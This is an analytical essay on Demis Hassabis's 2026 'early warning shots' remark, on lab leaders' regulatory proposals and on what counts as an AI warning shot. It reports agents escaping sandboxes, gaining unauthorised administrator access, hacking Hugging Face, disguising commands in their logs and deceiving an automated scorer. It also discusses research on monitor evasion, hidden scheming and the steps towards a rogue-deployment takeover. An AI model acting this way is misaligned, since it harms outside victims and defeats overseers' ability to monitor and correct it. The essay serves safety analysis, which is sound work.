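Hassabis's competitors quickly praised it. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it was "excellent". Their praise did not commit them to anything, and Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials to prepare them for it.

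The leaders still disagreed about how much power a regulator should have, as a comparison of their three plans in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* shows. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency like the one that oversees aviation, with the power to block a model's release from the first day. Altman wanted an American-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and reward compliance with access to models and markets. Hassabis's plan places the fewest demands on companies at the start, since a lab could decline to share its model until the rules became compulsory.

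All three plans raised concerns about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and lobbyists needed for a complicated certification process, while most smaller companies and open-source developers don't. The exemption for weaker models answers part of this objection, but a small company that built a frontier model would lose the exemption just as it became a serious competitor.

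Several people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI thought the plan was too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, was glad that Hassabis acknowledged the race between labs but complained that the plan left out what to do once a model turned out to be dangerous. That is slightly unfair, because the plan would eventually bar such a model from the American market and the body could coordinate a slowdown. But a ban on sales would not stop a lab from using the model to build its successor.

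Eli Tyre asked whether a company could avoid oversight by never releasing its model. Aaron Scher doubted that the body could verify or enforce a slowdown, and wanted a long-term international treaty. Connor Leahy argued that governments should prohibit superintelligence rather than give the industry regulatory power. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford thought the plan was better than nothing, but that FINRA was a poor model and could not replace government action. FINRA answers to a federal agency with powers of its own. Hassabis says his proposed body would be "federally overseen", but he doesn't name the agency in the essay.

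Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, made the opposite objection. He thought AI was similar enough to other software that existing laws and incentives could handle it. The Hugging Face incident, which became public two days after the essay, makes that position harder to defend, at least when applied to AI agents.

### The September call to slow down

On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that developers needed to pace the development of frontier models. He warned that rogue agents might be able to take over the entire internet in as little as six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the other three big American labs endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk was first, followed by Altman and then, in the evening, Hassabis, who wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that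 "the details need working through".

Hassabis's July plan already allowed for a coordinated slowdown, but as a power to hold in reserve. In September he supported slowing down as the right direction at "this critical moment", which suggests that the summer's incidents had made a slowdown seem more urgent to him.

Amodei conceded that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over competitors in authoritarian countries, mainly China. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, put more emphasis on the risk of falling behind. He also challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, the call for a slowdown was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. By 16 September, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) had reported that the industry was split over the idea.

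A reasonable answer to Sacks is that a company slowing down alone may lose its place to a less careful one, which is why the leaders wanted coordination. But the same argument lets every company endorse a slowdown without changing anything until the others agree.

### What does he stand to gain or lose?

The incidents mostly embarrassed Google's competitors. The 80,000 Hours timeline includes two other cases from before the Hugging Face attack, both involving OpenAI. In one, agents made roughly 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to share answers and ways out of their sandboxes. In the other, agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, though OpenAI says they did only "benign tasks" there. No Google model appears in the timeline, and Gemini's break-ins in May received far less attention. When Hassabis warned of hacking by agents, many listeners would therefore have thought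 of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Google also had commercial reasons to welcome a slower race. In early August Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, while OpenAI and Anthropic had released much stronger models, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Several leading researchers, including one of the heads of Gemini, had left for other labs. If a slowdown begins when models reach a certain level of ability, the companies in front have to stop first and those behind can catch up. A slowdown that held every lab at its current pace would help Google less, because it would preserve its rivals' lead.

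Google's new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, was out by 13 October, the day before the speech, judging from coverage in The News International. Even so, the Dublin remark does not fit very well with the suspicion of some AI industry critics that warnings about powerful AI are really advertisements for it. The Irish government had set the date of the summit, and "systems aren't that powerful yet" is a strange thing to say to promote a model.

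The design of the standards body is the clearest sign of self-interest. Labs would fund it, help write its first tests and take part voluntarily at first. Hassabis told Axios that being classed as a frontier lab would be a "prestige kind of asset". Alternatives such as Senator Bernie Sanders's push to outlaw the most advanced AI could be much harsher. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

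Hassabis also gains personally. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026) contrasted him with Altman, Amodei, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose reputations got in the way of a clear message.

But these warnings carry risks for him and for Google. Gemini would have to pass the same tests as its competitors. If a Gemini agent did serious damage in 2027, anyone suing Google could point out that its most famous scientist had predicted such incidents. If nothing serious happened by the end of 2028, people might take his later warnings less seriously.

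### The case for sincerity

Hassabis was giving much the same warning before the incidents happened. In February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris, he told Axios that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep it safe. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement on AI safety, and he took the lack of cooperation as a bad sign. That June, he told Wired (2025) that it could be "very bad" if developers built the first advanced systems unsafely or gave them the wrong values. He does not mention the risk of wrong values, known as misalignment, in his quoted remarks from Dublin.

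He also repeated the message to audiences with no power to regulate him. In a talk at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the labs and asked for "fleet-footed" regulation, much as he later asked for agile rules in Dublin. The same talk includes an example of DeepMind giving up possible revenue. It released AlphaFold's predicted structures of about 200 million proteins for free, although he acknowledged that keeping them would have been hugely valuable.

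His change of job in August fits the same pattern. According to Euronext, he told staff he was giving up the chief executive's post because AGI was close. The move is weaker evidence than it looks, because Google was losing senior people and trailing its rivals at the time, and companies in that position often change their leaders.

Hassabis's May interview with Axios supports both readings. He admitted that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative". He had recently said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", and he wanted governments, economists and the public to feel more urgency. So he does choose dramatic language for effect, but the effect he said he wanted was preparation, and he complained that economists he knew were still not taking AGI seriously enough. "Early warning shots" may well be another such phrase, chosen to make people act on something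 he believes.

It is less certain that he would sacrifice much to act on that belief. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI, and several employees said publicly that they had resigned over the deal, Axios reports. One of them, the safety researcher Alex Turner, pointed out that Hassabis had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner also says that Hassabis later co-wrote the announcement in which Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons. Hassabis maintains that the company's principles have not changed. The dispute is about military use rather than runaway agents, but it is relevant to how far a lab leader's stated principles can be relied on when they conflict with the company's interests.

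Hassabis's concern about the danger is probably genuine, because he expressed it early and has maintained it in front of very different audiences. His preferred remedy deserves more suspicion, because even a sincere person can favour the regulation that is easiest for their own company, and Google could easily accept what he has proposed. He could make the proposal more convincing by having Google follow it first, for example by giving outside examiners 30 days with each new Gemini model and publishing what they find.

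## What counts as a warning shot?

People use "warning shot" to mean either a limited failure that gives evidence of a much larger danger or an event that changes people's minds about that danger. Speakers often intend both, because they expect the evidence to persuade people. But evidence often persuades nobody, and the Hugging Face incident meets the first definition much more clearly than the second.

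### Evidence and persuasion

An event is evidence of a danger if it is more likely to happen when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer will disastrously lose control of an AI system, then learns of an incident that is three times as likely if this will happen as if it won't. The official should raise the estimate to 25%. The incident is equally strong evidence even if the official ignores it.

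The persuasion definition comes from an online discussion among AI safety researchers. Under this definition, a warning shot is an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as officials and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI, the risk that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The example given was an AI system that tries to take over the world but manages to take over only North Korea.

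Strong evidence can fail to persuade. The August 2026 essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists incidents that it says should have alarmed people earlier. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, with AI doing about three quarters of the work. In April, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model could hack its way out of a sandbox, but the details were deep in a 244-page document. Neither case drew much reaction from policymakers.

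An event can also persuade people without being evidence. If the public wrongly blamed AI for a power cut that spread across a continent, many people might change their minds about AI.

A third usage requires much more harm. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where existential risk is a common topic, the entry *Warning shot* reserves the term for a global catastrophe that reduces existential risk by making people more concerned about future ones. The entry calls anything else that raises concern, even a persuasive book, a "warning sign". None of the 2026 incidents comes close to a global catastrophe. Most people now use the phrase for much smaller events, as Hassabis did.

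### What the percentages measure

The researchers who discussed the persuasion definition also tried to quantify it. A "50% warning shot" convinces more than half of the relevant people who had been sceptical or dismissive of the danger, while a "10% warning shot" convinces about a tenth of them. The percentages do not measure how likely the event is or how much of the whole population is worried.

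In a parliament of 100 members, 80 of them sceptics, a 10% warning shot would convert eight and leave a large sceptical majority. A 50% warning shot would convert more than 40, and most members would then take the danger seriously.

The higher bar may be too high to be useful. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, one participant doubted that even COVID would change the minds of half of those who had dismissed the risk of far worse pandemics. The person who had proposed the 50% bar replied that smaller failures would not meet it, because sceptics could dismiss an AI agent embezzling some money, for example, as an isolated case. But the same person accepted that a series of small events could work as well as a large one, and that such a series was much more likely.

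A series of events could persuade many sceptics even if each one persuades only a few. If each event converts a tenth of the sceptics who remain, seven events will convert just over half. Later events would probably convert a smaller share, since the people who are easiest to convince change their minds first and everyone else gets used to the news.

### Is the term circular?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that the idea is confused because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People say they will worry about AI once there has been a warning shot, but they count an event as a warning shot only if it worries them, so their promise is circular.

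Branwen also argues that early failures will look harmless, almost by definition. If an AI system tries to deceive someone and does no damage, the attempt will seem amateurish, perhaps even adorable, like a small child's threat to kill an adult. Adults laugh at the child because they know that nearly all children grow up to have normal morals, but nobody has that assurance about AI.

The main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in early 2023. Branwen says Microsoft treated the threats as a bug to patch, while the public turned them into songs and memes. Later models imitated Sydney, but by then it was a joke and few people saw it as a warning.

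The circularity is a problem for anyone who waits for a warning shot without saying what would count as one. It is less of a problem for an observer, who can survey the same sceptics before and after an incident and count how many changed their minds. The evidence definition isn't circular, although people can disagree about how strong the evidence is. Branwen's claim that nothing bad happens in a warning shot is too strict, because the agents at Hugging Face copied private code and one of Anthropic's models deleted a real company's records. This harm is small only compared with the danger that the incidents may point to.

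The point about appearances is harder to answer, because the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police is the kind of failure that people laugh about and forget.

### Criteria fixed in advance

One way to avoid this circularity is to write the test down first. A sceptic might agree to reconsider if an AI agent ever breaks into an outside organisation that nobody told it to attack, which either happens or doesn't. A rule like this could also have helped inside OpenAI, where staff saw agents using a forbidden channel in June and judged that the run could continue. If the company had decided beforehand to stop any run in which agents used that channel, nobody would have had to make that judgement.

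However, the people who write the criteria must foresee what an early failure will look like. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and tried them on ten reported incidents.

Under the criteria, assessors first ask whether AI was a cause of the incident and whether existing rules exclude the field, as they often do for military uses. They then check a short list of events that require immediate escalation even without confirmed harm: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and loss of developer control. For other incidents, they ask whether several share a root cause and should count as one, how severe the harm is on a five-level scale, whether it crosses borders, and whether it is reversible. Finally,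 they ask whether a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, revealed a fault that other systems may share.

For each incident, the researchers worked out which question would have triggered a response and what evidence was available at the time. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

| Result | Incidents |
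|---|---|
| Escalate: countries need to coordinate | Chinese state-linked hackers using Claude for espionage; mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian-aligned disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert: share information or offer support | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
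| Discard: no international response | An alleged ricin plot; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to tell the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The Moltbook case is the closest to a classic near miss. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let software log in to other services. AI was involved, no exclusion applied and nothing on the immediate list had happened. The actual harm was at level two or three, below the level four needed for escalation, but criminals could have used the tokens to cause harm at level four or five. The case therefore produced an alert only because of the near-miss question.

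The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part. They were hard to apply to harm that builds up from many small cases. Grok users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak, but no single image was severe enough to trigger a response. The researchers escalated the case by counting the images together, though they say it did not reach level four in any one category of harm on their measured scale. The decision to escalate seems to have depended partly on their judgement, which written criteria are meant to reduce.

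The discarded ricin plot shows another weakness. It failed at the first question because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, but in the early days, when a warning would be most useful, investigators often won't know.

Under existing laws, companies may not have to report a warning shot that causes no harm. Gomez and colleagues reviewed the rules as they stood in April 2026 and found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, mostly require companies to report incidents only after harm has occurred. They found no binding AI rules that require companies to report near misses, although aviation and other industries have long examined theirs.

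The study is small, and the same team wrote and applied the criteria. The ten incidents were also prominent, so the test is weak evidence of how many false alarms the criteria would raise in everyday use.

Advance criteria therefore answer only part of Branwen's objection. They can settle whether a specified event has happened, but they can't make anyone accept that it points to something worse. They also depend on someone reporting the event. Developers usually see the first signs of danger, and, according to the study, they have the least incentive to tell anyone.

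### "Clean" warning shots

Some policy researchers distinguish "clean" warning shots, in which AI clearly plays the central role. The Mexican break-ins did far more damage than the one at Hugging Face, but a person chose the targets, so a sceptic can treat them as ordinary crime with better tools. Similarly, if someone used AI to design a virus, scientists might never find out where the virus came from, let alone whether AI had helped.

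The Hugging Face incident was an unusually clear example of a warning shot, because no human told the agents to attack the company. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the incident was new and that it got attention partly because the labs themselves stressed its importance. That may partly explain the attention, but the argument understates the difference between an agent that follows an attacker's orders and one that chooses its own target.

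The incident was less clear-cut at first. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not whose it was. That became clear five days later, when OpenAI came forward. A clean warning shot may therefore require a developer that is honest about its role, as well as a clear cause.

"Clean" describes only who or what was responsible. The agents were taking a hacking test with their usual safeguards switched off, so people can still argue about what the incident implies for ordinary products.

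### Which definitions does the Hugging Face incident meet?

The Hugging Face incident clearly meets the evidence definition for a specific claim. It is direct evidence that a leading developer can fail to notice for days that hundreds of its agents are attacking another company. Anthropic's models had also attacked real organisations during tests, so the cause is less likely to have been one company's mistake. The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems will one day try to seize power, because these agents were trying to pass a test.

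The Hugging Face incident would probably also have met the criteria that Gomez and colleagues wrote before it happened. Their list for immediate escalation includes loss of developer control, and OpenAI plainly lost control. They might have given it only an alert, as they did with the coding agent, which they also classed as a loss-of-control case. But the near-miss question would still have led to an alert, since other labs turned out to have similar problems.

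The persuasion definition is harder to apply. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's Sam Altman for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general called the incident "unprecedented and alarming". The letters show that officials were paying attention, but not that any signatory had previously dismissed the danger or now worries about anything beyond OpenAI's security.

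Opinion polls from the following weeks found plenty of concern about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In an October poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast. The main finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September, was that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

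These figures measure how worried people were after the incident, not how many had changed their minds. If the 27% outside Quinnipiac's concerned group are the remaining sceptics, a 10% warning shot would mean concern had risen from about 70%. A 50% warning shot would mean it had risen from 46% or less, a remarkable change in ten weeks. Even a rise that large could have had other causes, such as the September call by lab leaders for a slowdown. The figures also cover the general public, while the definition is about people with influence over AI. And according to a Quinnipiac dean, Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself becoming a threat, though the Hugging Face incident was much closer to the second.

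The incident may well have been a 10% warning shot among American officials, but nobody has measured this. There is no good evidence that it was a 50% warning shot.

### Which sense did Hassabis mean?

Hassabis used the phrase mainly in the evidence sense, to say what the incidents indicate about later systems. He did not claim that they had changed anyone's mind. Reporters understood him that way. The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026) summarised the incidents as early warning shots of the technology's "potential for harm", and The News International explained that the same weaknesses have bigger consequences as systems get stronger. He obviously hoped to persuade people too, since he asked companies and governments to do more, but that was his aim in giving the warning, not part of what he said about the incidents.

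He could therefore call the incidents warnings and "not that major" in the same sentence without contradicting himself. A warning shot in the evidence sense has to be small compared with the danger it points to. He explained the small scale by saying that the systems are still weak, which is also a reason to expect worse incidents, because they won't stay weak for long. But if the harm at Hugging Face was small mainly because of what the agents happened to be looking for, the warning is more urgent than he suggested and applies to the models that labs are testing now.

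The sentence is partly self-defeating as persuasion, because a listener who already thinks of these incidents as bugs to patch can now quote a famous AI scientist calling them minor.

Hassabis's forecast also has the problem Branwen describes. If no major incident happens by the end of 2028, Hassabis could say the extra security work succeeded, while a sceptic could say the danger was never there. To make the forecast testable, he would have to say in advance what counts as "major" and how much work is enough, and he specified neither in his quoted remarks.

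## Will small failures be seen before a catastrophic one?

Hassabis's remark assumes that weak systems will fail first and do little harm, and that someone will notice and understand those failures, so developers can learn from them before a strong system fails. If the incidents stayed small because "systems aren't that powerful yet", as quoted in The News International, then severity rises with capability. The events of 2026 support the first assumption better than the second.

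### The case for early warnings

The optimistic argument is that people should see small failures first. To cause a catastrophe against human opposition, an AI system would have to get out of its sandbox, obtain computing power, avoid detection and resist being shut down. Many systems that can do only some of this will probably exist before one that can do it all, so many should try and fail before any succeeds, and people should catch at least a few.

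AI risk researcher Ben Garfinkel made a similar argument in 2020, quoted in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). He said that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it "well before the point where it's catastrophic" and would then presumably stop building systems that keep failing in the same way.

The run-up to the Hugging Face incident is consistent with this. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* begins its account on 8 May, when an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that required files it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get them by tricking the internal service that supplied agents with software. Other agents later reached the internet through the same service, and on 26 June agents gained administrator access to it. The break-in at Hugging Face came on 11 July, nine weeks after the first failed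 attempt. Every step left traces in OpenAI's records.

Small failures are also common. METR has documented 44 cases of agents from big AI companies defying their users' wishes, escaping from test environments or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta is also among the companies whose models have hacked real systems during tests.

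But an early failure can also make later ones more likely, because a model may learn from a failure that developers don't catch during training. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July were ones OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first board and the route to the internet were open.

### Why warnings may become rarer

At Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith analysed the risk that AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. He put it at about 5% by 2070, and raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

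Carlsmith uses "warning shot" for a case where people see and correct this kind of behaviour in a comparatively weak system. He expects such cases because weak systems are easier to correct and worse at predicting when someone will correct them. His examples include breaking out of contained environments, getting unauthorised access to resources and manipulating the signals that reward a model. Five years later, the agents in the Hugging Face incident did the first two and tried hard to do the third.

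He argues that early warnings are more useful because the system involved is easier to control and researchers and governments have longer to understand what happened. If much stronger systems follow within months, there is little time to act on the evidence, although a company can withdraw a product quickly.

However, some failures cannot appear early, because they require abilities that weaker models lack. Carlsmith is especially worried about a system that behaves well during testing while planning to seek power after release. To do this, it must understand itself, the people around it and the difference between a test and real use.

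The same understanding may then make warnings rarer. A system that can see why power and resources would be useful may soon also see that getting caught would set it back. Systems might therefore misbehave openly only briefly, or never, even if AI improves gradually in other respects. Developers would see fewer incidents and might conclude that they had solved the problem, or that earlier systems had misbehaved only because they were stupid.

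Training can create the same false impression. If a developer penalises a model whenever it catches the model lying, the model may learn not to lie, or it may learn to avoid only the lies that the developer can detect. It would do equally well in the developer's tests either way. Carlsmith compares crude early deception to the lies of children, which adults spot easily, but catching those lies is poor preparation for dealing with a liar much cleverer than the adults.

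Carlsmith says only that the period when AIs misbehave openly might be very short, and the 2026 agents are some evidence against this. They recognised that they were breaking rules and made little effort to hide it from people. But they tried to deceive the automated scorer, which they believed would decide whether they passed. This suggests that agents may start hiding their rule-breaking from people once they believe that people's judgement affects the result.

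### Cotra's argument

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, thinks it "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, she describes the agents as in an unusual middle ground, skilled enough to run long, complicated projects but seemingly uninterested in hiding them from people.

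Agents already had some of the means to do so. They developed a way to make their records show one command while they ran another, and Wijk and colleagues found such altered commands in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones. They discovered the tampering only on their second-to-last day at OpenAI.

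Cotra expects later agents to pay more attention to people. Companies may include more human judgement in training, or agents may learn to treat humans as a possible help or obstacle. Later models might also stop reasoning in readable English. Investigators would then have to ask another AI system what had happened, with no independent way to check its answer.

The investigation already came close to this problem, because the AI agents that read most of the material ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) describes one AI analyst that failed to identify an agent's use of stolen credentials as clearly malicious. A second AI analyst suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the concern, partly because the agent had "approval from the board",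 which meant the agents' own message board.

The Hugging Face incident also had an outside victim, which not every incident will have. An agent that secretly used its own company's computers, or corrupted the next model's training data, might do more damage without anyone outside noticing. Even in July, OpenAI began its main response after an alert about the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, not about the attack on Hugging Face. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data.

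Finally, companies may remove the warnings without removing the cause. Cotra argues that if a company shelves a model that misbehaves and tries a slightly different training method, it may end up with a model that "just happens" to hide the problem. This can also happen on a smaller scale within training, when developers delete only the runs in which a monitor caught cheating and the model still learns from the cheating that the monitor missed.

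Cotra's argument is partly a forecast, and companies are adapting. After July, OpenAI put more computing power into monitoring models' reasoning, and staff who see a message board now know what it can lead to. Her case is strongest for misconduct that stays inside a company, because outsiders depend almost entirely on the company to find and disclose it.

### What "more than 50% of the way" means

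In a Substack post at the end of August, Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", a line quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. She was measuring from the reward hacking that researchers knew about six months earlier, in which a single agent typically edited a test so that it would pass or opened a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that continued after many of their runs had ended.

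She compared how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-term their aims were, and how much they deceived. She judged that AI systems were more than halfway from the earlier cases to a takeover that begins inside an AI company.

The figure is not a probability, and her six-month forecast covers only the first of the steps towards a takeover that she set out in an explanation added on 30 August. She thinks that by about the end of February 2027, agents will probably be *capable* of setting up a "rogue deployment", meaning AI agents that keep running inside a company without its permission. They would then have to disable the systems meant to find them and bring newer models into the group. The company would have to hand over more and more of its work to AI, and governments and armed forces would have to come to depend on AI. She gave no dates for these later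 steps.

Nobody has also defined how to measure the distance between editing a test and controlling a company, so someone who thinks the last steps are by far the hardest could accept all of Cotra's facts and put the figure at 5%. The six-month comparison is more informative than the percentage because it shows how quickly the failures grew.

One event at OpenAI slightly resembles her second step. Axios reported that on 19 July a different internal model found a secret key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make itself a new administrator credential. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the earlier agents had left the key for a successor, but a newer model did inherit their access.

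Some readers of the post doubted that a takeover was so close. One listed methods including advanced nanotechnology, biological weapons, nuclear weapons and a sudden coup by robots, and thought that most would not be available within six months. Cotra's explanation that the six months apply only to a rogue deployment largely resolves this objection. But much of the argument then depends on later steps, which are affected by what companies and governments choose to do.

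Another reader thought "rogue" might be the wrong word for systems that were trying very hard to finish a task and found hiding information useful. An expert named Buckley had made a similar point to Live Science before Cotra's post, and Haggstrom quotes him in *Going rogue*. Buckley said the models "didn't develop their own agenda", and blamed a test that rewarded success while relaxing the normal controls.

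This is probably right about the agents' original motive, but it only partly answers Cotra. An agent could set up a rogue deployment simply because it would help with a task. And some agents in July took part in experiments that could ruin their own runs to get information for others. It is unclear how selfless this was, because many of them believed they would fail anyway. The agent that had started one set of experiments backed out of a riskier version when it thought its own answer would probably pass.

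Several people asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on machines with no outside connection. A commenter on *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thought this would have been possible at modest cost and that current models could not have escaped. That is a good objection to how OpenAI ran the test, and Hassabis proposed something similar in Dublin. It is a weaker answer to Cotra, whose scenario involves agents that need access to a company's systems to do its everyday work.

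### An illustration with 20 failures

Whether small failures serve as a warning depends on how likely people are to notice them. Suppose 20 small failures happen before a catastrophic one, and people notice each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that they miss all 20 is (1 − *p*)^20, so the chance that they notice at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^20. The number 20 is only illustrative, and nobody knows the real value of *p*.

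| Chance of noticing each failure | Average number noticed out of 20 | Chance of noticing at least one | Failures needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 99% | 21 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 64% | 90 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 33% | 228 |

Even poor detection will almost certainly catch at least one failure if there are many. But if agents become ten times better at hiding, there must be about eleven times as many failures for people to have the same chance of catching one. If Carlsmith is right, more capable systems may also make fewer attempts that are likely to fail.

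The assumption that each failure is noticed independently is optimistic. *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace* quotes a July report in TIME that OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a system that was "not monitored by default". A gap like that affects every failure on the system at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody is watching, and a 40% chance of noticing each failure if somebody is. The average chance of noticing each failure is still 20%, but the chance of noticing at least one of the 20 falls from 99% to 50%, and more failures would hardly raise it.

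Agents can also share ways of hiding. After one agent posted its method for disguising commands, others copied and improved it. A larger group of human conspirators is usually more likely to have a leak. Here, Platformer notes, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, and no agent did so. But so much communication also made the group easier to notice. The agents' heavy activity took down the software service on 4 July.

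Companies' discoveries aren't independent either, since Anthropic searched its old test records only after OpenAI's announcement. Such a search can turn one discovery into several, but it depends on someone making the first discovery.

The calculation also treats noticing as a single event. OpenAI's staff had noticed the message board before the break-in, but the leaders responsible for the response had not understood what it meant. OpenAI later wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique of its report, objects that the company wrote "could" rather than "should". If a failure counts as noticed only when someone with the authority to stop the work understands it, *p* was much lower than OpenAI's alerts suggest.

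### Is detection keeping pace?

The number of reported incidents cannot show whether small failures will be seen before a catastrophic one. Reports could rise because agents are misbehaving more or because companies are searching harder and being more open, and they could fall because models are safer or because they are better at hiding misbehavior.

Testing the monitors directly would be more informative. METR is developing assessments in which its staff try to get bad behaviour past a company's monitoring. If testers planted 100 violations and the monitors caught 60, *p* would be about 0.6 for violations of that kind. Repeating the test with each new model, and letting the model try to evade the monitors, would show whether detection was improving. The tests would still provide little evidence about tricks that no tester had thought of.

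OpenAI has tried something easier: running newer monitors on old records. The automatic review system it uses in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face incident. The review that had revealed the growth in elaborate cheating during training also found a rise in unauthorised communication, so the records did contain signs that monitors could detect. But OpenAI had improved the monitors used in that review with the incident in mind, so the review is a weak test of whether they would catch something unfamiliar.

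Delays in detection are another useful measure. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face and 54 days to detect the intrusion into an Australian government portal. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip. Shorter delays with stronger models would be encouraging, though these figures exclude incidents that nobody ever finds.

Two separate reviews of the same records could give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose one team finds 30 incidents, another finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's incidents, so its 20 are probably about a third of the total, or 60. Together the teams found 40 different incidents, so both missed about 20. This works only if the teams tend to miss different things, so two AI reviewers based on the same model would be a poor choice.

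The public also depends on companies to disclose what they find. If a company notices one failure in five and discloses one in ten of those, each failure has a 2% chance of becoming public. With 20 failures, the company has a 99% chance of noticing at least one, while the public has a 33% chance of hearing about any.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach in 2026 was partly luck. Linch argues in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that OpenAI probably felt forced to come forward because Hugging Face had already gone public. Platformer points out that American law did not require OpenAI to publish as much as it did. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that European reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach.

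The outside investigation did not cover the agents' later activity on OpenAI's own network. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, wrote that the public evidence did not rule out a lasting rogue deployment there, although he doubted it had happened. One commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called for the kind of access and editorial independence that American air-accident investigators have.

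The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. Cotra thinks researchers should be able to study it under much tighter security. To test her prediction that agents hide more when they expect humans to look, researchers could rerun parts of the incident and tell the agents that people would read their records.

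## Would a visible failure make companies and governments act?

After the 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic repaired faults they had found. It is much less certain that a visible failure would make companies or governments accept a sacrifice such as slower development. People who worry about AI have argued over this since at least 2022.

### The case for expecting a reaction

The pseudonymous lc (2022) puts the optimistic view bluntly in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Replying to people who took COVID-19 as proof that governments ignore even huge disasters, lc thought a pandemic was the wrong comparison because it looks natural and gives the public nobody to blame. After an AI disaster, lc argued, people could blame a company, much as Americans turned their anger on the nuclear industry after the Three Mile Island accident.

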